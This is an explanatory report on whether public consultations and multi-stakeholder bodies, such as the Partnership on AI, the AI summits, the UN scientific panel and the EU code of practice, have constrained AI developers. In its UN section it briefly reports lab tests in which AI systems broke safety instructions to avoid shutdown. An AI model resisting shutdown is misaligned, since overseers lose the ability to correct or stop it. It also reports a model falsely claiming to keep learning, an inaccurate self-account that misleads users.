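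Researchers could learn more by studying what developers do just after they learn how they compare with rivals. Evaluators with access to several companies could record how long each one tests its models, how much computing power it uses for safety research and how often managers overrule safety staff, before and after a rival publishes a perplexity score. If companies that discover a close rival cut their testing more than companies that discover a large gap, the warning from 2013 applies to AI. If companies agree on limits and keep to them, Fudenberg and Koh's account fits better.

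It would also help to estimate decisiveness. Researchers could check how often the first developer to reach each major ability over the past five years was the one that had the most computing power or the best score six months earlier. The more often that favourite won, the more small leads matter, and the riskier it is to tell close rivals about them. The answer could change once AI systems do most of the research, so researchers would have to repeat the study, and they would need the companies' internal records of models that nobody outside has seen.

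## Have public consultations changed what companies build?

Since 2023 several AI companies have asked members of the public how their models should behave. Outsiders can trace few changes in the products to these consultations. The clearest changes are one principle about disability that Anthropic added to Claude's rules and some amendments to the rules OpenAI publishes for its models. None of the consultations let the public decide whether a company should build or release a model.

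### OpenAI's grants for democratic methods

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratically deciding what rules AI systems should follow. Applicants had to choose from questions OpenAI supplied, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). The questions covered only how models behave, though OpenAI accepted that people might also want a democratic say on AI's economic effects.

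Nearly 1,000 teams and individuals from 113 countries applied, and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose ten teams. Each team recruited its own participants and combined their answers in its own way. One gave people voting tokens to spread across many statements, so they could show how strongly they felt. Another used a mathematical method to pick a few positions that together reflected the range of opinion.

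A team called Collective Dialogues looked for rules that opposing groups could all accept. Every guideline it produced with American participants, even on vaccines, had more than 72 per cent support among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. But each session included a few people who thought it was always wrong to restrict which questions an AI assistant answers, and the majority outvoted them.

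OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many of the funded teams saw opinions change often, sometimes from day to day, so a single vote is a weak guide to lasting values. Some teams also found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. OpenAI published the teams' code and set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models, but it did not name any model or rule that the grants had changed.

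### How Anthropic recruited 1,002 Americans

Anthropic trains Claude with a *constitution*, which in 2023 was a list of principles that its employees had compiled. That year the company worked with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, to find out what would happen if the public wrote the list. CIP considered public input crucial because AI would affect how people everywhere work and communicate.

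Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They all worked for Anthropic or CIP, so the organisations that ran the experiment also judged its results. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. The company's tools didn't let the researchers select by race.

Participants also had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this filter, many people submitted confused or irrelevant statements. The filtered participants were probably more interested in AI than most Americans. Huang and colleagues didn't expect the filter to skew the sample much, because 58 per cent of Americans already knew of ChatGPT, but far more people have heard of a product than have recently both talked and read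 about it.

On the website, the researchers asked participants to "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" The site used Polis, an open-source platform that shows people short statements and lets them agree, disagree or pass. After 30 votes, participants could add their own statements for others to vote on. The researchers started with 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants added 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

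CIP then removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicated or impossible to teach a model, which left 275. It also removed some that went beyond how a chatbot should answer, such as a proposal to keep AI away from people with criminal records. CIP and Anthropic had agreed the criteria in advance, but *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account, concedes that reasonable people could disagree with some of these decisions.

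### How a popular statement can fail

Polis groups people who tend to vote the same way. It places each participant on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, then looks for clusters on it. In this experiment it found two groups, with 708 and 386 people before the researchers removed invalid participants.

A statement's *group-aware consensus* is the estimated share of people who agree with it in one group, multiplied by the share in the other:

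GAC = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

The score is 1 if everyone agrees with a statement and 0 if nobody in one of the groups does. Huang and colleagues kept statements that scored about 0.723 or higher. Suppose group A has 650 people, group B has 350, and everyone votes on three statements.

| Statement | Agree in A | Agree in B | Agree overall | GAC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
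| 1 | 585 (90%) | 140 (40%) | 72.5% | 0.36 | fails |
| 2 | 650 (100%) | 245 (70%) | 89.5% | 0.70 | fails |
| 3 | 559 (86%) | 301 (86%) | 86.0% | 0.74 | passes |

Statement 1 has a large majority overall but fails because most of group B rejects it. Statement 2 also fails, although it has more supporters than statement 3. Even if everyone in group A agrees with a statement, 97 dissenters in group B, fewer than a tenth of all voters, are enough to block it.

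A majority was often not enough in this process, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it as a kind of majority rule. Still, the method protects only minorities that vote alike on many issues. If a rule would harm 5 per cent of the people in each group and only they object, its score is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and it passes easily.

Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95 ideas. They matched the number because they knew the training method worked with a list like Anthropic's. They didn't base the cut-off on any theory of how much agreement makes a rule legitimate.

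The method also discards disputes without settling them. One statement put the common good above individual preferences and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither was included in the public constitution, so it gives no guidance on which should come first. Huang and colleagues left the model to weigh conflicting principles, and say that people should have much more influence over such choices.

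### From statements to principles

The researchers merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." This produced 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's constitution, and about half of the ideas overlapped. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It also described behaviour to encourage more often than behaviour to avoid.

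Anthropic's list had four principles meant to avoid offending people from non-Western or poorer cultures. The public's list had none, although respect for non-Western perspectives was among the researchers' 21 examples. Only Americans took part, and Claude users elsewhere might have voted differently.

In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a second model picks the one that better fits a given principle. Many such choices are used to train the first model to favor the kind of answer that was picked. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data, the settings and the number of training steps. Any consistent difference between the two models should therefore come from the constitutions.

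### How the two models differed

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows are Elo scores, a type of rating used in chess, here based on which model's answers people preferred. On the usual Elo scale, a 22-point lead means winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just statistically significant, while Anthropic's account reports no significant difference. It is also unclear which model did better, because the paper calls the score "harmlessness" in the text and "harmfulness" in the table.

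The clearest difference was in a test of social bias, which asks questions without giving enough information to answer them and checks whether the model relies on stereotypes. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, especially disability and physical appearance. Anthropic described the overall difference as "clear but small".

On political questions, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion. It apparently did so because the public's rules, on which it was trained, asked it to be impartial.

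Individual answers show that principles can have effects voters might not expect. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model gave evidence that it was real, while the other model took no position. But the public model refused to tell a scary story, apparently because its constitution favours the response that is "least scary". It also said that it was continuously learning and getting smarter, which fits a principle about "learning from mistakes and improvement". The other model said that its knowledge came from its initial training and didn't change with new experiences.

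People who voted for that principle probably wanted the model to improve, not to boast of improving. They never saw how a principle would change a model's answers, and Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples in future. Nobody directly measured whether the public model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a developer can use public rules without making a model less capable, but weaker evidence that the model will do what people meant.

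The two models were only for research. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from this experiment to Claude's constitution, one encouraging respect for disability rights. This changed a commercial product, but it was only one addition from a list of 75 principles.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the old list with a 79-page document, which the law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* calls unprecedented. According to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, experts in law, psychology, philosophy and other fields helped write it. No comparable public vote appears to have preceded it.

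### Meta's weekend forum

Meta gave its participants more time to think. On 28 and 29 October 2023, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should treat their users. Meta chose the countries, and researchers at Stanford University designed the event with Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy.

According to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), the polling company YouGov looked for participants by interviewing about 16,300 people from its online panels, a third of whom were interested in taking part. Of those the organisers invited, 39 per cent attended and completed the final survey. The researchers weighted the results to match each country's population, but weighting by age or education can't fully correct for any differences between people who give up a weekend to discuss chatbots and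 those who don't.

Participants considered 38 proposals, including some on whether chatbots should use emotional cues and whether people should be allowed to use chatbots for romantic relationships. They read arguments for and against, talked in small groups by video, questioned experts, and rated the proposals before and after the event. Another 1,108 people completed the surveys without joining the discussions. Their answers were meant to help show whether the event caused any changes in participants' opinions. Stanford reported each country's results separately, and no rule required Meta to adopt the proposals that participants supported.

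Broxmeyer (2024) reports in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that majorities accepted that chatbots could seem human and use past conversations, as long as users knew. Support for some proposals changed by as much as 20.5 percentage points. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in all four countries, including from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent in the United States.

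A consultation may therefore make the public friendlier to a company without giving the company any new obligations. Meta's forum was still better than the bottom rungs of Arnstein's ladder, because outside advisers checked the briefing materials and participants became more aware that chatbots repeat biases in their training data.

It is harder to find anything Meta changed afterwards. Broxmeyer, its governance director, wrote that teams were reviewing the findings because they "can help plan for future work". Meta's page about these forums, updated in March 2026, mentions no change to a chatbot. The only product change it describes is a tool for muting speech in Meta's virtual worlds, which followed an earlier forum on bullying in the metaverse.

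### OpenAI's Model Spec in 2025

The team OpenAI set up after its grant programme later ran a consultation on the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company had already run pilot studies with about 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on an exercise with roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

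Researchers showed people prompts on sensitive subjects, each with four possible answers, instead of asking them to read the Model Spec. Participants ranked the answers and gave their reasons. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and OpenAI looked for differences between the two rankings.

People agreed with the AI model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI seems to have compared answers in pairs, in which case people would agree with a random ranking about half the time. The 80 per cent figure may overstate support for the Model Spec, because OpenAI had trained the AI model partly on data about human preferences. The model might have ranked some answers highly because people tend to like them, regardless of the Model Spec's rules. Most disagreements concerned politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

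Researchers turned these disagreements into proposals for new rules, writing some themselves and having a reasoning model write others. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some changes, postponing others and rejecting the rest as impractical or wrong in principle. Proposals that affected the rules with the highest authority were less likely to be adopted. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

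This exercise came closer to changing products than Meta's, because OpenAI uses the Model Spec to set its models' intended behaviour. But OpenAI selected the prompts, interpreted the answers and decided which changes to accept. Since participants already agreed with most of what they saw, the consultation mostly tested whether OpenAI would adjust details.

### What has followed

Meta held another forum in October 2024 with 887 people from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025), the forum was about how AI agents, which carry out tasks for people, should interact with them. In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States answered questions about agents in an industry-wide forum. Including other companies makes it harder for any one company to choose questions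 that suit it, but the questions still came from the industry.

*Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) lists newer efforts outside the companies, including a citizens' assembly on AI in Snohomish, panels in Utah and the Engaged California programme. These are meant to influence public policy, so they can consider questions that a company wouldn't ask about its own chatbot.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in collective alignment. No frontier developer appears to have promised in 2026 to follow the result of a public vote.

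### Are these exercises market research?

In November 2026, Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, argued that Anthropic's experiment was little more than "market research". It objected that companies ask people how they would adjust the technology but not whether it should exist, and that companies are then free to use or ignore the answers.

The first part of this criticism is correct. All four exercises were about how models should behave, while polls suggest that many Americans also want a say in whether companies build superintelligence. Huang and colleagues warn that work like theirs could distract from public input into how companies are run and governed. The participant who proposed keeping AI from people with criminal records tried to answer a broader question, and the moderators removed the proposal.

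The second part is mostly correct too, because the companies kept the power to decide which results to use in their products. Anthropic told participants on its website that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". It trained a model on their rules but did not sell that model.

However, companies normally keep market research private, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI published their data and much of their reasoning. Outsiders can therefore compare what people wanted with what the two companies did. Ordinary market research may still have more influence, because companies can lose customers by ignoring it but risk only some criticism by ignoring a consultation.

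Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* policy memo claims that the method increases representation, accountability and transparency. The claims about representation and transparency are fair, at least for Americans. The accountability claim is much weaker, because participants could do nothing if Anthropic later dropped their principles.

### How the companies answer

Kris Rose, who worked on governance at Meta, told Democracy Technologies after the 2023 forum that the company's commitment to democratic input was "very real". By June 2026 he had moved to IBM, and he wrote that many of the early initiatives were "nice to have" and easy to keep away from the main decisions. He still thinks consultation can work, with the public setting priorities and experts working out how to achieve them.

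Meta also says that its forums often deal with long-term questions, so the effects may take years to appear. This explanation is reasonable for a forum held last year but less convincing for one held in 2023, because companies have replaced their chatbots several times since then.

OpenAI has a better reason for not simply adopting what people prefer. Its participants judged one conversation at a time, so they couldn't see dangers that arise only when millions of people use a model, such as large-scale political manipulation. A rule that looks sensible in a single chat could help someone run a propaganda campaign. But OpenAI could explain that danger to participants and ask them again before rejecting their proposal.

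Amodei said in a February 2026 podcast that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution. According to Obsolete, he added that he wouldn't do this today because legislation is so slow. Legislatures may be slow, but Meta's participants discussed 38 proposals in a weekend. A standing panel could review a constitution between major model releases.

### A council backed by federal contracts

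The legal scholar Kevin Frazier wants companies to face consequences for ignoring the public. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a "People's AI Constitution Council" of 100 randomly selected Americans. They would train for three months in how AI and its constitutions work, then serve for two years.

The council would choose three constitutions from drafts submitted by AI companies, research organisations and anyone who collected 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would analyse the drafts and test how models trained on them behave. Companies could still train their models however they liked, but they would have to offer a model that follows one of the three constitutions to win federal contracts. Frazier expects few companies to give up federal contracts, and thinks many private customers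 would ask for the same standard.

This would give citizens more power than any of the four consultations did, because a company couldn't ignore their decision without losing money. It would also avoid forcing one set of values on every model. But the companies have the most experience of writing constitutions, so all three winners could easily be drafts the companies wrote, perhaps with small differences. CAISI would also have a lot of influence, since it would probably help prepare the training and could recall the council to suggest amendments.

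A council of 100 would also leave some people out. If members were chosen at random, a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population would have no member on about 37 per cent of councils, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. People outside the United States would never have a member, even though they use the same models.

A more basic problem is that a company could adopt the constitution the council chose and then train a model that often departs from it. CAISI would need to test whether models follow each principle, which Huang and colleagues were unable to do in 2023. The government would also have to enforce the condition fairly, and its "supply chain risk" label for Anthropic gives some reason to doubt that it would.

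Even if all of this worked, the council would decide how models behave, not whether companies should build more powerful ones. Frazier's method could apply to that question too. For example, a council could decide what evidence of safety a developer must provide before its next large training run, and the government could refuse contracts to developers that go ahead without it.

### What would count as real influence

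A consultation can show that the public has influence only when the public wants something the company doesn't. If they agree, the company can do what it had already planned and call this democratic. Before the next consultation, a developer could publish its own preferred answers and promise to adopt any proposal that passes an agreed threshold of support. It could keep a narrow right to refuse proposals for safety reasons, and an outside evaluator could judge whether each refusal was justified.

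Researchers could then measure the effect on products. If participants approved 40 new principles, the developer could add 20 at random to its next model and the rest to the one after. Outside testers would check the first model's behaviour on all 40. If behaviour had changed much more on the first 20 than on the rest, the consultation would have caused the difference, because chance alone decided which principles went first. Testing later versions would show whether the changes lasted.

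The most convincing evidence of influence would be a company acting against its commercial interest because of a consultation. For example, a developer might give up a profitable feature that engages users, or delay a model for six months, because a representative panel had voted against it after hearing both sides. None of the consultations since 2023 has led to a decision like that, or asked a question that could have.

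## Have multi-stakeholder bodies constrained frontier developers?

A company that runs its own consultation chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers. It should have less control in a multi-stakeholder body, where governments, researchers and campaigners also take part. Leading AI companies have joined such bodies since 2016, and a few have got companies to publish safety plans or let governments test models early. None has clearly made a frontier developer cancel or delay a model. Most can't punish a member that breaks its commitments, but a law with large fines now backs the European Union's code of practice.

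### The Partnership on AI

In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a non-profit to study AI's effects and promote good practice. Apple and OpenAI joined in 2017. Companies supplied much of the money, but people from outside industry held half the board seats, and charities, universities and other non-profits came to make up most of the roughly 100 members.

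Staff and groups of members wrote the Partnership on AI's publications. In 2019 they warned that the algorithms American courts used to assess defendants were not fit for deciding whom to keep in jail. The conclusion was firm, but it did not concern the main products of the companies that founded the Partnership. In October 2023 the Partnership published guidance for companies that release large models, recommending more precautions for more capable ones. The guidance was voluntary, and the Partnership had no power to inspect the companies.

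Baidu, the only large Chinese company to join the Partnership on AI, left in 2020, reportedly because of the cost. In October that year the digital rights group Access Now resigned. It wrote that civil society had a shrinking role, and that it had not seen the Partnership change the companies' attitudes or get them to consult outside groups regularly. The Partnership also did not support the ban Access Now wanted on facial recognition for mass surveillance.

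This is one former member's judgement, but the Partnership's design makes it plausible, because the directors from outside industry held half the votes on its board but had no say in how Google or Microsoft were run.

### The summits from Bletchley to Delhi

Governments have more power over companies than a non-profit does, and in 2023 they began holding international summits on AI. Britain invited about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and a few civil society groups to the first, at Bletchley Park that November. More than 100 organisations and individuals signed an open letter complaining that the summit left out the workers and communities AI affects most.

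At the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, officials from 28 countries, including the United States and China, and from the EU agreed on a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration required nothing of companies, and two other results mattered more. Before the summit, Britain asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies, and six did. At the summit, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with the companies that governments should test new models before release.

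The companies were slow to keep that promise. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of them had still not given Britain's new AI Safety Institute access to models before release. Its American counterpart reached agreements on early testing with OpenAI and Anthropic later in 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). These agreements are a real change in conduct, but they are voluntary and don't oblige a company to hold back a model that tests badly.

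The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the most specific promises. Sixteen companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, that defined the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below that level.

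METR counted twelve companies that had published such frameworks by early 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs before the Seoul summit, so the summit did not prompt those. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published their first ones, xAI's only as a draft, in the days around the deadline, which is good evidence that the promise caused them to act.

Keeping to the frameworks has been harder. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public weeks before it published details of the safety tests, and 60 British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which also seems hard to reconcile with the Seoul text. No official body had the job of deciding whether either company had broken its commitments.

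Later summits included more countries but asked less of developers. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign, and the statement added no new safety commitments for companies. In Delhi in February 2026, nearly 90 countries and international organisations, this time including the United States, endorsed a declaration that dealt mainly with access and economic development. Several companies also promised to share aggregated figures on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. These promises are useful to countries like India but don't limit what anyone builds.

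### The UN's count of excluded countries and its scientific panel

The summits' hosts decided whom to invite, whereas every country has a seat at the United Nations. In 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres appointed an advisory body of 39 experts from governments, companies and universities. In its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, the body counted 118 countries that belonged to none of the seven prominent AI governance initiatives. Only seven countries belonged to all of them, and the remaining 68 UN members belonged to some. The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) notes that all seven countries are in the developed world.

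The advisory body recommended a scientific panel and a regular dialogue among governments. It did not recommend an agency with power over developers at that stage. The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue by consensus in August 2025.

Guterres chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to AP (2026). They serve in a personal capacity and include two Americans and two Chinese. Most are AI experts. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The Assembly approved the appointments in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate said that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". The Assembly decides such questions by majority, so the American objection didn't stop the panel, but the panel has no authority over American companies.

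The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, warns that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It adds that governments that wait for clear proof of a danger before regulating may act too late. According to The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*, the report states that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". It cites laboratory tests in which systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

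Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, those in China 35, and the rest of the world 13. The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* quotes the report's description of the organisations that could independently assess models as "embryonic". Most countries also lack the expertise to judge frontier models, so their delegates may attend meetings on AI governance and still depend on what the companies tell them.

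The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would make people see the panel's evidence as political. But Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* quotes the panel's own summary, which calls for stronger independent evaluation and common standards. Those calls come close to policy recommendations.

### Disputes over the panel's independence

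Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the UN's AI panel. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that those countries wanted some role in guiding the panel and nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The UN's climate panel gives governments much more control, since they approve the summary of each report. But its assessments take six to seven years, and the AI panel has to report every year.

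Both groups wanted to keep technology companies from influencing the panel. Oweke doubts they have succeeded, because four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. Four is far from a majority, and a panel without anyone from industry would know less about the newest models, but outsiders need to know what each member stands to gain.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, point out that the panel's report names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions, and contains no declarations of members' interests. They don't take this as evidence that anyone has captured the panel. They also criticise the report for smoothing over disagreements among members, and for relying on developers' own data while warning that developers mostly test their own systems.

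A September article in the British outlet Byline Times, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), went further, reporting that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies it assessed, naming OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties don't show that the donors changed a finding, and the report's warnings are unflattering to developers. Publishing every member's interests would still be an easy way to answer the charge.

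### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations from industry, civil society and elsewhere. Other accounts put attendance above 4,000. People had submitted more than 1,500 written contributions over the preceding six months.

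Tanner and colleagues report that governments at the meeting put building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), legal scholars compared the delegations' statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to respect international human rights law, but the statement from the large bloc of developing countries and China didn't mention human rights. The scholars thought access to the technology was the one recurring subject on which governments might make commitments.

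The dialogue's two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote its outcome, a summary of what they had heard. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which they saw views converging:

- AI has great promise as well as risks, and countries need capacity and not just access;
- gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop and govern AI;
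- developers and governments must respect human rights throughout a system's life and protect children in particular;
- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to meet.

Almost any frontier developer could agree with all four points without changing its plans. None of them is a prohibition, although civil society groups had asked for the summary to include prohibitions. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* lists biometric mass surveillance and AI that makes it easier to build biological weapons among the things they wanted prohibited.

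The UN's other new AI body, the AI for Good Global Commission, has a narrower membership. The UN's telecommunications agency launched it in July, bringing together heads of state, UN officials and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that it has no members from civil society or universities. The commission's job is to widen access, not to restrain its corporate members. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) argues that the UN's general approach has the same weakness, because spreading AI to poorer countries quickly requires private investment, which could make those countries more dependent on the largest firms.

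Agreement within the UN has since become harder. On 25 November a General Assembly committee passed a Russian draft resolution on the UN's role in non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with the United States, the EU and Japan against. The draft supported the panel and the dialogue, called for wider access for developing countries, and warned against a few companies and states monopolising AI, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

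The vote is a weaker measure of support for UN work on AI than it appears. Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected mainly to the procedure, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), and Russia had proposed the text, which can't have helped. Zambia's reason for abstaining is more revealing, because universal membership is of little use to a country that can't afford to send experts. Zambia said that developing countries had no secure funding to take a meaningful part in the next dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

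### How the EU wrote its code of practice

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe to document their models and have a policy for respecting copyright. Companies with the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs in this group. It describes the duties in only a few paragraphs, so it provides for a code of practice to spell out how companies can comply.

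The European Commission's AI Office opened the process to anyone with a relevant interest. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the first meeting on 30 September 2024. They included model developers, firms that build products on the models, trade associations, authors' and publishers' groups, civil society organisations, academics and independent experts.

The AI Office selected thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, who ran four working groups and wrote the text. Most were academics or policy researchers, and Bengio chaired the group on reducing risks. Participants could comment on each draft in writing and at meetings, but they didn't vote on it and couldn't block it.

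The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. They missed the official deadline of 2 May and finished on 10 July 2025. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers would have to assess. By the third, it had become one of several further risks for them to consider. The final text requires developers to assess four risks in every case:

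- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over AI;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that the process favoured model developers. The developers had special workshops with the chairs, while most other participants attended crowded online meetings where they could do little more than type questions and vote for other people's. The Commission had planned the workshops from the start because the developers would have to follow the code. That is a good reason to ask them whether a test is practical, but a weaker reason to give them more time to argue about which risks should count. The change on discrimination matched what industry wanted, although the chairs may have made it because the Act defines systemic risk narrowly.

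Companies complained too. Shortly before the chairs finished, the heads of more than 40 European firms, including the French developer Mistral, asked the EU to postpone important parts of the Act for two years.

### What the code requires, and who signed

The final code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most capable models. They must write a safety framework, decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and send the AI Office a report on each model when they release it. They must also let independent evaluators test each model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. If a model contributes to a serious incident, they must file a first report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

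When the Commission published its list in August 2025, 26 companies had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

A company that refuses the code must still comply with the Act. Following the code is a straightforward way to show compliance, but Meta has to do so by other means and can expect more questions. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta's revenue was about $200 billion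 in 2025, so its maximum fine would be about $6 billion.

It is too early to know how much the code has changed what developers do. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final safety framework, then published one that August, a few weeks after signing the code. But most of the large signatories already had frameworks, and their reports on new models go to the AI Office, so outsiders can't easily compare them with earlier practice. The Commission doesn't appear to have fined a frontier developer or withdrawn a frontier model yet. The EU has also shown that it will delay its own rules. In the summer of 2026, it postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI by 16 months.

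### Does wider membership mean weaker commitments?

| Process | Who took part | Who drafted | Result | Binding? | Did developers change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI, from 2016 | About 100 companies, charities and universities | Staff and members | Research and guidance | No | No clear case |
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries, the EU, invited companies and experts | Officials | Declaration, plan for early testing | No | Yes, they published policies and later allowed some testing |
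| Seoul, 2024 | 16 companies at first, with governments | Governments and companies | Safety commitments | No | Yes, several published their first frameworks |
| Paris, 2025, and Delhi, 2026 | Dozens of countries, companies, civil society | Officials | General declarations, company pledges at Delhi | No | No clear case |
| UN scientific panel, 2026 | 40 experts | The experts | Preliminary report | No | No clear case |
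| UN Global Dialogue, 2026 | 163 countries, over 1,000 organisations | Two co-chairs | Summary | No | No clear case |
| EU code, 2024–25 | Nearly 1,000 participants | 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs | Detailed code | The code is voluntary, the law behind it is not | Probably a little, but it is early |

The summits and the UN meetings suggest that a body has to choose between many members and strong commitments, because a text everyone must accept can't be stricter than the least willing member will allow. Suppose five governments would accept limits of strictness 9, 8, 7, 5 and 1 on a scale of ten. If all five must agree, the strictest limit they can adopt is 1. If they leave out the most reluctant government, the other four can agree on 5, but that limit won't bind the government they left out, which may be the one with the leading developers.

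Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, told an audience in Geneva that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". She said smaller groups of countries could act first instead of waiting for a global structure, as coalitions have done on climate change (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*).

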